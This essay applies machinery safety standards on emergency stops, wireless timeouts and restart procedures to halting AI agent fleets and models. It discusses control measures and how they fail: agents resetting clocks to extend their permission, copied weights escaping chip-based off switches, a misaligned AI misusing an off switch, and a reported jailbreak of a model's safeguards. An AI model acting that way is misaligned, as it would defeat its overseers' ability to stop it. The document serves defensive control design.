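Regulators had been working on the problem since the early 1980s. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) issued a booklet on microprocessors in industry in 1981 and fuller guidelines in 1987 (Brazendale, 1995, *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector*). By then, the German testing organisation TÜV was certifying safety PLCs against a draft national standard, VDE 0801. That draft and American work contributed to IEC 61508, the general international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. The consultancy exida dates the first vote approving IEC 61508 to 1998.

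IEC 61508 covers a safety system from first concept to decommissioning. One reason was an HSE analysis of 34 control system incidents, in which 60% of the failures were "built in" before the system entered use. Brazendale, of the HSE, warned that the sample was too small to generalise from, but other studies of software also pointed to faulty specifications. If a specification omits a danger, a program that follows it will omit the danger too, and testing against the specification will not reveal the gap.

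A safety PLC is a programmable controller built and certified to run safety functions in software. According to Control Design, its logic circuits contain several test points, a typical output has more than one device that can interrupt the current, and its power supply fails in a predictable way. Many models also test each output by switching it off for a fraction of a millisecond, which is long enough to show that the output can still open but too short for a contactor to react.

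This gives the safety PLC an advantage over the monitoring relay, which makes most of its checks only when someone uses the circuit. But no electronic test can confirm that pressing the button will open its contacts, so someone still has to press it from time to time.

Networks raised a similar problem, because factories wanted stop commands to share cables with ordinary data. IEC (2017) sets out the "black channel" approach, in which the safety devices at each end do not rely on the network between them. The sender typically adds an identity, a sequence number and a checksum to each message. The receiver can then reject a message that the network has corrupted, repeated or delivered to the wrong place, and it stops the machine if no valid message arrives in time. Only the devices at the two ends need safety certification, so ordinary network equipment can carry the messages.

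### Performance levels

ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions in five performance levels, from a to e, by how often they fail dangerously. A dangerous failure means the function won't work when someone needs it. A broken wire that stops a conveyor is a nuisance but not a dangerous failure.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours | Average time to a dangerous failure |
|---|---|---|
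| a | 10 to under 100 | 1.1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 to under 10 | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 1 to under 3 | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 0.1 to under 1 | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 0.01 to under 0.1 | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

The 2015 edition of ISO 13850 sets a minimum of level c for the emergency stop. It also accepts SIL 1, the lowest of the four safety integrity levels in IEC 61508. SIL 1 is slightly laxer because it allows up to 10 dangerous failures per million hours. If the risk assessment calls for a higher level, the designer must meet it.

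For parts that wear out with use, the calculation starts from B<sub>10D</sub>, the number of operations at which 10% of a batch have failed dangerously. A typical figure for an emergency stop button is 100,000. If someone presses the button once a week, it takes 100,000 ÷ 52 ≈ 1,923 years to reach that number. The standard assumes a constant failure rate, so the mean time to dangerous failure is about ten times as long:

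MTTF<sub>D</sub> = B<sub>10D</sub> ÷ (0.1 × operations per year) = 100,000 ÷ (0.1 × 52) ≈ 19,200 years.

With 8,760 hours in a year, that is about 0.006 dangerous failures per million hours, which is better than level e requires.

A mean time to dangerous failure of 19,200 years means that about 1 in 1,000 of these buttons would fail dangerously during a working life of 20 years. The figure depends heavily on how often people press the button. If workers press it 50 times a day on 240 days a year because it is the handiest way to stop the conveyor, the mean time falls to 83 years.

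A reliable button is not enough to give the stop function a high level. For most designs, the standard credits a single channel with a mean time to dangerous failure of at most 100 years, or about 1.1 dangerous failures per million hours, which is level c. To reach level d or e, the designer has to add automatic fault detection, usually with a second channel. The designer must also add the failure rates of the controller and the contactors to that of the button. The maker of a safety PLC supplies a failure rate for its hardware, but there is no such figure for the program.

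### Why software gets no failure rate

Contacts weld and springs break at unpredictable times, but engineers can measure the rate of these random failures across thousands of parts. Software does not wear out. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Electrical, Electronic and Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Control Systems* (2011) classes software faults as systematic failures, which recur whenever the same circumstances do. A program's failure rate therefore depends on how often those circumstances arise, which nobody knows for an undiscovered error.

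Testing can't easily show that software is reliable enough to carry the stop command. To show with 95% confidence that a program fails less than once per million hours, engineers would have to run it for about 3 million hours without a failure, which would take about 342 years on one machine or one year on 342 machines. The result would apply only to similar conditions of use, and it might not hold after any change to the program.

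The standards instead set criteria for how people develop the software. Developers write down what each safety function must do, then check every later stage of the work against that document. Brazendale adds that they should record the test results for every version they issue, protect the working program from unauthorised changes and keep an exact record of its configuration.

Restricted programming languages limit the mistakes an engineer can make. An engineer setting up a safety PLC usually links ready-made, certified blocks, such as those for an emergency stop or a guard door, and has no access to the controller's memory. The manufacturer writes the underlying software in a more powerful language and must meet stricter requirements for it.

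For the highest level, ISO 13849-1 gives some credit for diversity, where two channels run programs that differ in specification, design and code. This avoids running two copies of a program with the same bugs. However, separate teams can still make the same mistake, particularly if they misunderstand the machine in the same way.

A safety PLC's level e certification therefore combines a calculated failure rate for its hardware with a judgement about the quality of its software. The judgement is well informed, but how much a given method reduces failures is still largely a matter of opinion. Expressing both as a single letter can make the judgement look like a measurement, which makes the British vote of 2006 easier to understand.

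### A small program can stop a large model

This approach is useful for AI mainly because the program that executes a stop can be far simpler than the system it stops. The block on the wholesaler's outgoing orders could have three yes-or-no inputs: whether someone has given the stop command, whether the spending monitor has tripped, and whether a supervisor has suspended the agent. It would release an order only if all three answers were no. A tester could try all eight combinations in a few minutes.

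The AI model behind the agents could not pass through the same process. It accepts almost any text as input, its behaviour comes from training rather than a written specification, and its developer may replace it every few months. But the block need not depend on how the model works, and it can stay the same when the model changes.

Eight successful tests would not show that the whole stop works, because the block also depends on an operating system, a network and cloud services, which contain millions of lines of code and have no performance level. The wholesaler can reduce this dependence by making the block the only route to the suppliers and ensuring that no order can leave unless the block is running. A crash would then stop the orders, just as a broken wire stops the conveyor.

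The draft of IEC 61508 also had a sensible rule for controllers that had not gone through the standard's process. As Brazendale describes it, designers had to assume that such a controller would make demands on its protection system at least once in 10 years. A similar rule for AI would prevent a developer from using a model's good behaviour in tests to justify a weaker stop. Ten years would probably be too long an interval, since the purchasing fleet places almost 3.5 million orders a day and has many chances to go wrong.

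Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act sets no minimum reliability for its "stop" button, and H.R. 9917 sets none for its four capabilities. A drafter could not simply copy level c, because much of an AI stop is software. Drills alone are also weak evidence of reliability. Even if the wholesaler tested its stop every week for a year without a failure, the stop could still fail about 1 time in 18. A better rule would require a small stop program with its own version number and restricted access, full tests of every version, and regular drills to catch faults in everything around the program.

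### When a learned component decides to stop

The harder case is a stop that depends on a trained model to recognise the danger. Suppose a camera and a neural network monitor the area around the press and stop the machine when a person appears. A safety PLC can still carry out the stop and have a performance level. But the network was trained on examples to recognise people, so reviewers cannot check a requirement such as "detect a kneeling worker" against a corresponding line of code.

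If the network misses 1 person in 1,000 and people enter the area 10 times an hour, it misses someone every 100 hours on average. That is 10,000 misses per million hours, 100 times the upper limit for level a. To match level d, it would have to miss fewer than 1 person in 10 million. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30 million test entries without a miss.

The comparison is rough because performance levels grade faults in the equipment, and a camera that overlooks someone may be working as designed. The misses are also unlikely to be random. A network that fails to recognise a worker behind a large steel sheet may fail every time, so the risk depends on how often people carry sheets past the press. An average over a test set can hide such a repeated failure.

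Excluding learned components altogether would also have a drawback, because a trained monitor might catch faulty orders that a spending limit misses. The wholesaler can get much of the benefit by letting the monitor add stops but never cancel, delay or veto one. The fixed limits should then be strong enough to work without the monitor.

The draft of IEC 61508 similarly let designers add up the credit for different protection technologies only if the systems were "functionally diverse", which generally meant that they measured different things and acted on different parts of the process. A trained monitor that reads the text of orders and a limit that counts money do measure different things, but if both act through the same block, they don't act on different parts of the process.

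A monitor that can only add stops may still do harm through false alarms. If it wrongly flags one order in a million, it will stop the fleet three or four times a day, and staff may switch it off. The wholesaler could have the monitor hold a single suspicious order and stop the whole fleet only when it flags a cluster of orders.

### Standards for AI in safety functions

Standards bodies are trying to address trained models, which the machinery standards were not written to cover. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in January 2024, classifies an AI component by its role and by how well existing methods can assess it.

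The component may make decisions within the safety function, as the camera at the press does, or only help engineers develop that function. It may also sit outside the function but still affect it, for example by creating dangerous situations more often, or be separate enough to have no effect. The purchasing model belongs outside the stop function but affects how often the company needs to use that function.

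The report then places the technology in one of three classes. Class I covers AI that engineers can assess with existing functional safety standards. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify further properties and methods that would provide adequate evidence. For Class III, no such methods are known. A small trained model with a few numerical inputs might qualify for Class II. A general-purpose language model that reads orders and decides when to stop the fleet would very likely fall in Class III.

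A technical report only gives information, so nobody can certify a product against this one. ISO and the IEC planned its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, as a technical specification in three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. A technical specification can set requirements but does not by itself create a presumption of conformity. Phoenix Contact's *The new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains that the Regulation already requires outside bodies to assess self-evolving components that ensure safety functions. Those bodies may have to judge trained components before they have an agreed test for them.

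## Wireless stops and what happens when the connection fails

A worker who clears jams along a 60-metre conveyor might wear a radio emergency stop on their waist belt. If the stop's battery dies or a steel door blocks the signal, pressing the button does nothing because the command cannot reach the machine.

In a wired stop circuit, a broken wire interrupts the current and stops the motor. Radio controls imitate this with a signal that the handset sends many times a second. The machine runs only while it keeps receiving that signal.

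### The repeated signal and the timeout

IEC 62745, a 2017 standard for "cableless" controls, covers the link between a handset and a receiver wired into the machine. The receiver checks every message and stops the machine if no valid one arrives in time, as with stop commands on a factory network. When the operator gives no command, the handset therefore sends "neutral" messages that maintain contact without moving anything.

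The time limit depends on a risk assessment at the machine and should not exceed half a second. The automatic stop must be at least as reliable as any other safety stop the system provides.

The standard calls this a passive stop. In an active stop, the handset sends a stop command, which is quicker because the receiver does not have to wait for the time limit. Some handsets send the command and then stop transmitting, so the machine still stops about half a second later if interference blocks the command.

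### Lost connections in the Machinery Regulation

Under section 1.2.1 of the European Union's Machinery Regulation, a failed or faulty wireless connection must not lead to a hazardous situation. Section 1.2.6 applies the same rule when a power supply or communication network fails, fluctuates or returns. Protective devices must then either remain fully effective or give a stop command.

Neither section requires the machine to stop when the connection fails. The 2006 directive required an automatic stop when correct control signals did not arrive. The new wording allows for machines that are dangerous to stop abruptly, such as a balancing robot that needs power to stay upright, but it leaves more to the manufacturer's judgement.

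Section 3.3.3 requires remote-controlled machines that travel, such as radio-controlled mowers, to stop automatically and immediately if the driver loses control, if the machine receives a stop signal, if it detects a fault in a safety-related part, or "if no validation signal is detected within a specified time". The Regulation does not specify the time. The same section exempts the travelling function from the general rules on stopping, including the emergency stop clause, so the loss-of-signal stop is especially important for these machines.

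### Buttons that look live but are not

In an emergency, a bystander could waste several seconds pressing the red button on a wireless handset that has a flat battery or belongs to a nearby machine.

The 1996 edition of ISO 13850 addressed this in a note advising care. The 2015 edition, as quoted in IDEC's *ISO13850*, requires at least one emergency stop to be permanently available on the machine, for example in a fixed position. The designer must also prevent confusion in at least one of three ways: a button that changes colour by lighting up when active, a cover over inactive buttons, or proper storage for handsets not in use.

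Peter Still, a member of several standards committees, argued in Hoist Magazine that a portable control should not be labelled as an emergency stop. The trained operator knows which button to press, but a passer-by cannot tell whether a handset is active or which machine it controls. IEC 62745 allows a handset to have either a "general safe stop", which is black or red without a yellow background, or a red and yellow emergency stop that works at all times. The draft second edition, due in June 2027, notes that a wireless device may not be a machine's only emergency stop.

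An illuminated button can also mislead people if its light shows the wrong state. *Use of illumination to differentiate between active and inactive emergency stop devices* (2019), a position paper from IFA, the German accident insurers' research institute, covers two faults. If the light is on but the stop is dead, the operator presses the button and nothing happens. If the light is off but the stop works, the operator may not try it, which is less serious because a handset supplements the fixed buttons. For handsets, IFA therefore wants monitoring of the first fault to be as reliable as the emergency stop itself. For the second, it accepts monitoring one performance level lower, but never below level c. When the monitoring detects either fault, it must stop the machine.

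The wholesaler might put a stop button for its purchasing agents in a phone app. The button could still look usable after the phone lost its signal. By the reasoning of machinery law, the app should visibly disable the button as soon as it loses contact, and the office should have a fixed control that does not depend on anyone's phone.

### Machines that may not run without supervision

The Regulation goes further for autonomous mobile machinery, such as driverless forklifts. Under section 3.2.4, these machines must, where relevant, have a "supervisory function" that lets a person remotely receive information and alerts and give limited orders. The machine must not be able to operate if this function is not active.

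The supervisor may stop the forklift, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state, but may not steer it through its ordinary work. The supervisor can give these orders only when they can see the working area, directly or by camera, and the forklift's protective devices are working. The forklift must carry out its safety functions whatever the supervisor orders, so it still has to brake for a pedestrian after a remote start.

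Such a short list of commands improves security, because an intruder who takes over the channel can do little with it. A remote control for the agent fleet could likewise let staff pause agents, resume them or cancel their orders, but not place new orders.

The drafting has two weaknesses. Read literally, the condition about seeing the working area would disable the remote stop when the camera failed. The forklift should presumably then halt by itself, because the supervisory function would no longer be working properly, but the text could make this explicit. The Regulation also defines the function as "non permanent" surveillance, so the equipment has to be active but the supervisor need not watch all the time, and an active link does not guarantee that anyone is paying attention.

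### False stops and the temptation of longer timeouts

A machine that stops whenever it loses its signal will sometimes stop when nothing is wrong. In *Wireless Coexistence in Mining*, Sunderman, Coder and colleagues tested a commercial wireless emergency stop of the kind a worker might wear near a mine conveyor. They exposed it to heavy Wi-Fi traffic while gradually weakening its own signal. The interference caused false stops, but the button never failed to send a real stop command.

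That is the right way for a stop to fail, although the test covered only one product and one kind of interference. False stops are still a problem. Sunderman and colleagues note that a sudden halt can damage the conveyor, and that frequent halts reduce output and make people more likely to bypass the system.

Lengthening the timeout is the obvious remedy. Suppose a handset sends 20 messages a second and interference destroys 30% of them at random. With a timeout of half a second, the machine stops after ten losses in a row. At 1,728,000 messages a day, that happens about

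1,728,000 × 0.7 × 0.3<sup>10</sup> ≈ 7 times a day.

(The factor 0.7 accounts for the message that arrives before each run of losses.) With a one-second timeout, 20 messages in a row must be lost, which would happen about once in 65 years.

Real interference is less random than this. A lorry parked in front of the antenna may block every message for several seconds, in which case the extra half second would not help.

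In *Design and Development of a Roaming Wireless Safety Emergency Stop*, Beuster, Cammin and colleagues (2024) measured how long a portable emergency stop took to reconnect to a receiver after losing contact. They simulated distance by weakening the signal and recorded 300 reconnections at each setting.

| Signal | Average time to reconnect | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.48 seconds | 0.51 seconds |
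| Weak | 0.50 seconds | 1.16 seconds |
| Barely usable | 2.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

A six-second timeout would have outlasted all of these interruptions. But a forklift moving at 2 metres per second would then travel 12 metres between losing contact and starting to brake, compared with 1 metre with a half-second timeout. Beuster and colleagues suggest better solutions, such as fitting the handset with two radios, or switching between receivers only when the machine is in a safe area.

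### A permission that expires after 30 seconds

The wholesaler could apply the same principle to its 400 agents. A permission server would send a renewal every 10 seconds, and each renewal would last 30 seconds. The block on outgoing orders would let an order through only while the permission was valid. At 40 orders per second, the fleet could place at most 1,200 more orders after losing contact.

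An expiring permission helps most when part of the fleet is cut off. If staff lose their connection to a cloud region whose 200 agents can still reach suppliers, a stop command will not arrive and the agents will go on placing 72,000 orders an hour. With an expiring permission, they will place at most 600 more orders in total before stopping.

The order block should check the permission, so that it also holds back queued orders once the permission expires. The agents must also be unable to change the timer, since an agent that could reset the computer's clock could extend its own permission.

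Withholding a renewal is a slow way to stop a fleet that is still in contact, so staff also need a direct stop command. Automatic renewal shows only that the server and the network are working. The wholesaler could also make renewal depend on the spending monitor and on a member of staff confirming once an hour that they are on duty.

A network fault lasting five minutes would halt purchasing for most of that time. That would matter little for office supplies, but an AI system that balances load on a power grid could cause a blackout if it stopped. It would have to hand over to a simpler controller when its permission expired.

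None of the four capabilities in H.R. 9917 takes effect automatically when contact is lost, because each requires someone to send a command that gets through. Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act does not mention lost connections.

### AI chips that need a licence to keep running

Some researchers would build the expiring permission into the chips that run AI models. Petrie (2025) argues in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that an "off" signal, like a radio control's stop signal, may not arrive. There is no reliable way to send one to a stolen chip in an unknown, shielded building with no internet connection.

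In this design, each chip contains thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as routing data, and works independently of the others:

1. The block generates a random number and sends it out, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever authorises use.
2. The authoriser signs that number with a secret key. The signed number is the licence.
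3. The block checks the signature against a public key fixed in its circuitry and, if it is genuine, adds to a usage allowance.
4. Every operation reduces the allowance. At zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work.

Because the block counts operations instead of seconds, nobody can extend a licence by changing a clock. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old licence. An attacker can try the same trick on radio controls by recording valid signals and playing them back, and the draft second edition of IEC 62745 adds levels of protection against this.

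An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them. Petrie estimates that each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

No one has tested the design in a working chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey published in April, calls it the most detailed proposal for a hardware kill switch but describes enforcement built into hardware as "largely theoretical". Petrie earlier proposed a version that uses security features chips already have. It would be quicker to introduce but easier to defeat by physical tampering. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) explores chips that slow down instead of switching off.

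### Outages, attacks and copied weights

The first objection to licensed chips is that a network failure could shut down computers that hospitals or banks depend on. Petrie proposes licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup. That would cover most outages, but the wholesaler's fleet could place more than 10 million orders before a three-day licence expired. Licences of this length could eventually disable stolen chips, but they are far too slow to serve as an emergency stop. A power cut would also be harder to recover from, because a chip's allowance returns to zero when it restarts, and it could not resume work until it received a new licence.

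The authoriser's keys are also an obvious target. A thief could issue unlimited licences, and a saboteur who destroyed every copy of the keys would disable the chips permanently. Petrie recommends backups in several places, separate keys for different batches of chips, and a rule that several independent parties must sign each licence. Requiring several signatures makes theft harder but outages more likely. If three of five parties have to sign, any three can block every licence by refusing or going offline.

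*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, raises the related open question of how to keep human hackers, or a misaligned AI, from using an off switch to shut down other AI systems. Someone who jams a radio stop on a factory floor halts one machine, whereas an attacker who disrupted a single licensing authority could halt thousands of data centres. Regional authorities with separate keys would therefore be safer.

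The objection about copied weights is the hardest to answer. A licence controls a chip, so it has no effect on a model that someone has copied to hardware without security blocks. No AI chip in use today has these blocks. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. At that rate, if every new chip had the blocks from now on, older chips would still provide about a quarter of the total after 20 months. Their share would keep falling, but they would still work, and a copied model might need only a few of them.

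Cloud companies can already suspend customers who run such a model on rented computers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that those customers can move to a provider in a less regulated country or use their own chips.

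## Setting the conditions for reset and restart

People approach a stopped machine to free a jammed part or help an injured colleague. If it restarts too soon, it can hurt someone who would have kept clear while it was moving. Machinery law therefore splits the machine's return to operation into separate steps.

### From stop to restart

Suppose a steel sheet jams in the car-door press. A worker hits the emergency stop, goes in through the gate and starts pulling the sheet out. If a colleague then comes back from a break and presses "start", the die won't close, because the stop command stays in effect after the worker lets go of the button.

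Someone usually has to twist or pull the button to release it, so a knock from a passing trolley does not cancel the stop. If the colleague assumes the button was pressed by accident and releases it, the die does not move until someone also gives a start command.

ISO added three details in the 1996 edition of ISO 13850. Only a manual action on the emergency stop device itself can reset it, so nobody can clear the stop from a distant control room. If people have pressed several devices, the machine cannot restart until someone has reset them all, which protects a worker who pressed a second button for a different reason. Where a pull-rope runs along a conveyor, the person resetting it should be able to see its whole length. If they can't, they should first inspect the machine along the rope to find out why someone pulled it.

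Section 1.2.3 of the European Union's Machinery Regulation requires a deliberate human action to restart a machine after any stoppage. A machine in automatic mode may restart by itself if doing so creates no hazard. For example, a conveyor that pauses because a stack of sheets is full could restart when a robot takes a sheet, provided that a fence keeps people away.

### Checking that nobody is inside

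Opening the gate in the fence also stops the press. If closing the gate restarted the press, a colleague could set the die moving by shutting the gate with the worker still inside. ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety controls, addresses this with a manual reset, a separate button that someone presses after closing the gate. The reset makes the press ready to accept a start command but does not start it.

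The reset button belongs outside the danger zone, where the person pressing it has a good view of anyone inside. Under the 2015 edition, the control system accepts the reset only when the person lets go of the button, so a jammed or taped-down button cannot keep resetting the gate. If the machine blocks the view, the designer can add a second button inside the fence. The last person out looks around, presses it, and then has a limited time to leave, close the gate and press the outer button.

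The Regulation is more flexible about the method. Under section 1.2.2, either the operator must be able to check from each control position that the danger zones are empty, or the control system must prevent a start while someone is in one. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning before it starts, and people must have time to get out or prevent the start.

### Unexpected start-up and personal locks

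ISO 14118 covers unexpected start-ups. A control fault, someone leaning on a start button, power returning after a cut, or gravity moving a raised part can cause one.

A conventional motor starter prevents a motor from restarting by itself when power returns after a cut. Pressing "start" sends current through the contactor's coil, and one of the contactor's own contacts then keeps that current flowing. A power cut opens the contact, so the motor stays off until someone presses "start" again.

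For longer jobs, such as replacing the die, the main measure in ISO 14118 is isolation. Workers disconnect the machine from its energy sources, lock the isolator, release or restrain any stored energy and check that the machine is dead. An emergency stop is not enough, because anyone can release the button and some circuits may still be live. Where reconnection could endanger people, the Regulation requires lockable isolators.

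In a lockout, each worker puts a personal padlock on the disconnector and keeps the key. If three people are working on a press, a clasp holds their three padlocks, and nobody can restore the power until all three are removed, so a worker who finishes early cannot switch the press on while the others are still inside. The US lockout rule lets an employer remove an absent worker's padlock, but only after checking that the worker is not on site and trying to contact them. The employer must also make sure the worker knows the padlock has been removed before they resume work.

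### Restarting a fleet of agents

Unlike a motor starter, cloud software often restarts stopped programs by default. The wholesaler's scheduler does this, as does Kubernetes, a common system for running programs across many servers. A stop for the 400 purchasing agents therefore has to be a stored setting that survives the restart of any program or server. The software that blocks outgoing orders should check this setting before every order and block the order if it cannot read the setting.

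A restarted agent can also bring the fault back. Agents often save notes so that they can resume a task, and an agent whose notes list a box of paper at one cent may keep buying after staff correct the price data. If staff delete the notes, the agent loses its list of past orders and may place them again. Staff should rebuild the list from the suppliers' records.

Queued jobs are the most immediate danger, because any faulty orders still waiting will go out as soon as the block is lifted. An agent that was still awaiting confirmation of an order when the stop came may also send that order again. If each order has a unique number, the supplier can reject the duplicate.

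Staff work on the fleet while it is stopped, as they would on a machine. An engineer might be halfway through correcting the prices when a colleague resumes purchasing, and the agents would then buy using a mixture of right and wrong prices. The wholesaler could copy the personal padlock by letting each person place a named hold on the fleet that only that person can remove. As with padlocks, it would need a procedure for when someone goes home and forgets to remove their hold.

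One person can often reset a press safely because they can see into the danger zone, but no one can inspect 400 agents in two cloud regions by eye, so the decision to reset them has to rest on records. The engineer who made the repair should show that the cause is gone, and someone else, preferably not the person under pressure to get purchasing running, should check the evidence. The agents should not be able to clear the stop or certify their own repair.

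A short restart procedure might be:

1. Keep the order block shut and turn off automatic restarts.
2. Save the logs and a copy of the queue, and find the cause.
3. Correct the cause, then replay the data that triggered the fault with the block still shut.
4. Remove faulty orders from the queue, clear the agents' notes and compare the remaining orders with the suppliers' records.
5. Have each person working on the fleet remove their own hold.
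6. Have a second person check the results and reset the stop. No agent starts yet.
7. Give a separate start command to ten agents, and start the rest only after a trial.

The trial needs to be long enough to reveal a remaining fault. Ten agents together place one order a second, or 600 in ten minutes. If the fault still affected 1 order in 1,000 at random, a ten-minute trial would have a 55% chance of producing no faulty orders (0.999<sup>600</sup> ≈ 0.55). The trial would need about 3,000 orders, or 50 minutes, to have a 95% chance of producing at least one, and staff would still have to recognise it.

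Seven steps would be excessive after an accidental press, and a slow restart gives people a reason to hesitate before using the stop. The wholesaler could have a shorter procedure for false alarms, in which a second person checks the queue and resets the fleet. After a brief network failure, the agents could resume automatically when their permission is renewed, as a machine in automatic mode may. But a restored connection should never cancel a stop that a person or the spending monitor has triggered.

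### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 two of the most capable AI models went offline for more than two weeks. Reports differ on whether the US government shut them down or restricted their export. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026) wrote in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* that Anthropic "was ordered to suspend access". The government restricted access only by foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off everyone to comply.

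Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos has fewer and went only to selected cybersecurity partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent the company a letter. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter covered all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

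The letter was an "is informed" notice, which tells one company that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether the notice could cover access to the model, because a user who sends a prompt receives an answer, not the model. A company filed a lawsuit on similar grounds on 23 June. A government that wants a power to stop AI models would have a stronger legal basis if it passed a law for that purpose.

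The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. But according to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the government's concern. An official told Axios (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026) that the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security apparatus, a condition that no repair to the models could have met.

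Access returned in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of named organisations but kept it on Fable 5. He found the safeguards appropriate, though Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that it was unclear how Anthropic had dealt with the original concerns. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to general use the next day.

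By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also flags harmless coding requests more often. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards. Thomas and colleagues report that, under the terms in Lutnick's letter, Anthropic also agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

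Parts of this resemble a good machine restart, including the outside test of the repair and the return in stages. It is less certain that the stop removed much danger. Anthropic found that weaker models already on the market could identify the same vulnerabilities, though the company had an interest in that finding. According to S&P Global, however, the head of the export control bureau said the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model.

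### Waymo's freeway suspension

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) set its conditions more clearly when it barred Waymo's driverless taxis from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026. Waymo had already paused freeway rides nationwide in May because of the same hazard, after its cars drove into freeway construction zones. It resumed them in late July after saying it had updated the software, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

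On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The DMV's order bans driverless rides and driverless testing on freeways but not on city streets. Waymo then also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, where the DMV has no authority.

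Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they are designed to handle. The DMV will review the corrections and decide whether Waymo can return, but it had given no timeline by 18 November. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so it can gather evidence without sending out driverless cars.

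In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesman said the November incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions. That recurrence is a good reason not to accept a software update as proof that a hazard is gone. The update may still have reduced incursions, but checking that would require the rates before and after it. The DMV's published conditions also don't set a pass mark. If the fleet encountered 1,000 active construction zones a week, even a 99.9% success rate would mean an average of one incursion a week.

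### Restart conditions in the AI mandates

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires a halt in a safe state but has no rule on restarting. A provider could argue that a system complies even if it resumes by itself a minute later.

The AI Kill Switch Act before the U.S. Congress sets no technical conditions for ending a shutdown order. If a company asks for reconsideration within the 48-hour limit, the Secretary of Homeland Security has five days to answer, and no answer counts as a refusal. That process would end within about a week, whereas the controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days. A company that repaired its model in the third week could still go to court, but a court would normally consider whether the order was lawful, not whether the repair works. The weights and telemetry that the company must preserve would at least help it find the cause of the problem.

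The British clause NC12 is closer to machinery practice because it requires preventive steps before operation resumes. But Waymo's summer update was also a preventive step, so a drafter should require evidence that the step works.

An order to stop an AI system should name the fault, the evidence that would show it has been fixed, the person who will judge that evidence and a deadline for the decision. Lifting the order should permit a restart but not trigger one, so that the operator can first check queues and saved state. If the regulator does not yet know the fault, the law could still let it issue the order, but the order would lapse after two weeks unless the regulator named the fault or gave reasons for an extension.

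## Limiting speed and force instead of stopping

Some jobs need a person and a moving robot in the same place. On a car door assembly line, a robot might hold a heavy door at a comfortable height while a worker fits the hinges. A fence would keep the worker away from the door, and an interlocked gate would stop the robot whenever the worker came near.

An emergency stop is little help when a gripper is 20 centimetres from a worker's head and moving towards it at 1 metre per second, because the gripper arrives in 0.2 seconds. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), technical specification ISO/TS 15066, covers robots that work beside people while their motors have power. It therefore relies mainly on limiting in advance what the robot can do.

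### Four ways to share a workspace

Part 1 of the robot standard ISO 10218 is for robot manufacturers, and Part 2 is for integrators, the companies that build a robot into a particular workplace. The 2011 edition listed four methods for people and robots to share a workspace but gave almost no detail. ISO/TS 15066 supplied the detail, and the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 incorporated most of its requirements.

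| Method | What the robot does when a person is near | Place in ISO 10218-2:2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored standstill (in 2016, "safety-rated monitored stop") | Stands still with its power on, while the control system checks that it does not move | General safety functions, 5.5.8 |
| Hand guiding | Moves only as the person guides it by hand | Collaborative applications, 5.14.4 |
| Speed and separation monitoring | Keeps its distance, and slows down or stops if the person comes too close | Collaborative applications, 5.14.5 |
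| Power and force limiting | May touch the person, but not hard enough to exceed set limits | Collaborative applications, 5.14.6 |

An integrator can combine these methods. The door robot could move quickly while the worker is away, slow down as the worker approaches and limit its force once they are within arm's reach.

The new edition also bases the required reliability of a robot's safety functions on the harm the robot can do. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) describes a "Class I" robot as one with a moving arm of at most 10 kilograms, a force of at most 50 newtons and a speed of at most 250 millimetres per second. Its safety functions need only performance level b, whereas those of stronger or faster robots need level d. The 2011 edition required level d for all robots.

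### Why "collaborative robot" disappeared

Manufacturers sell light robots with rounded edges as "collaborative robots" or "cobots". The name suggests that the robot is safe wherever a customer installs it. Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* reports that Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots questioned this in 2016 by asking whether a weak robot would still be acceptable if it handled a knife.

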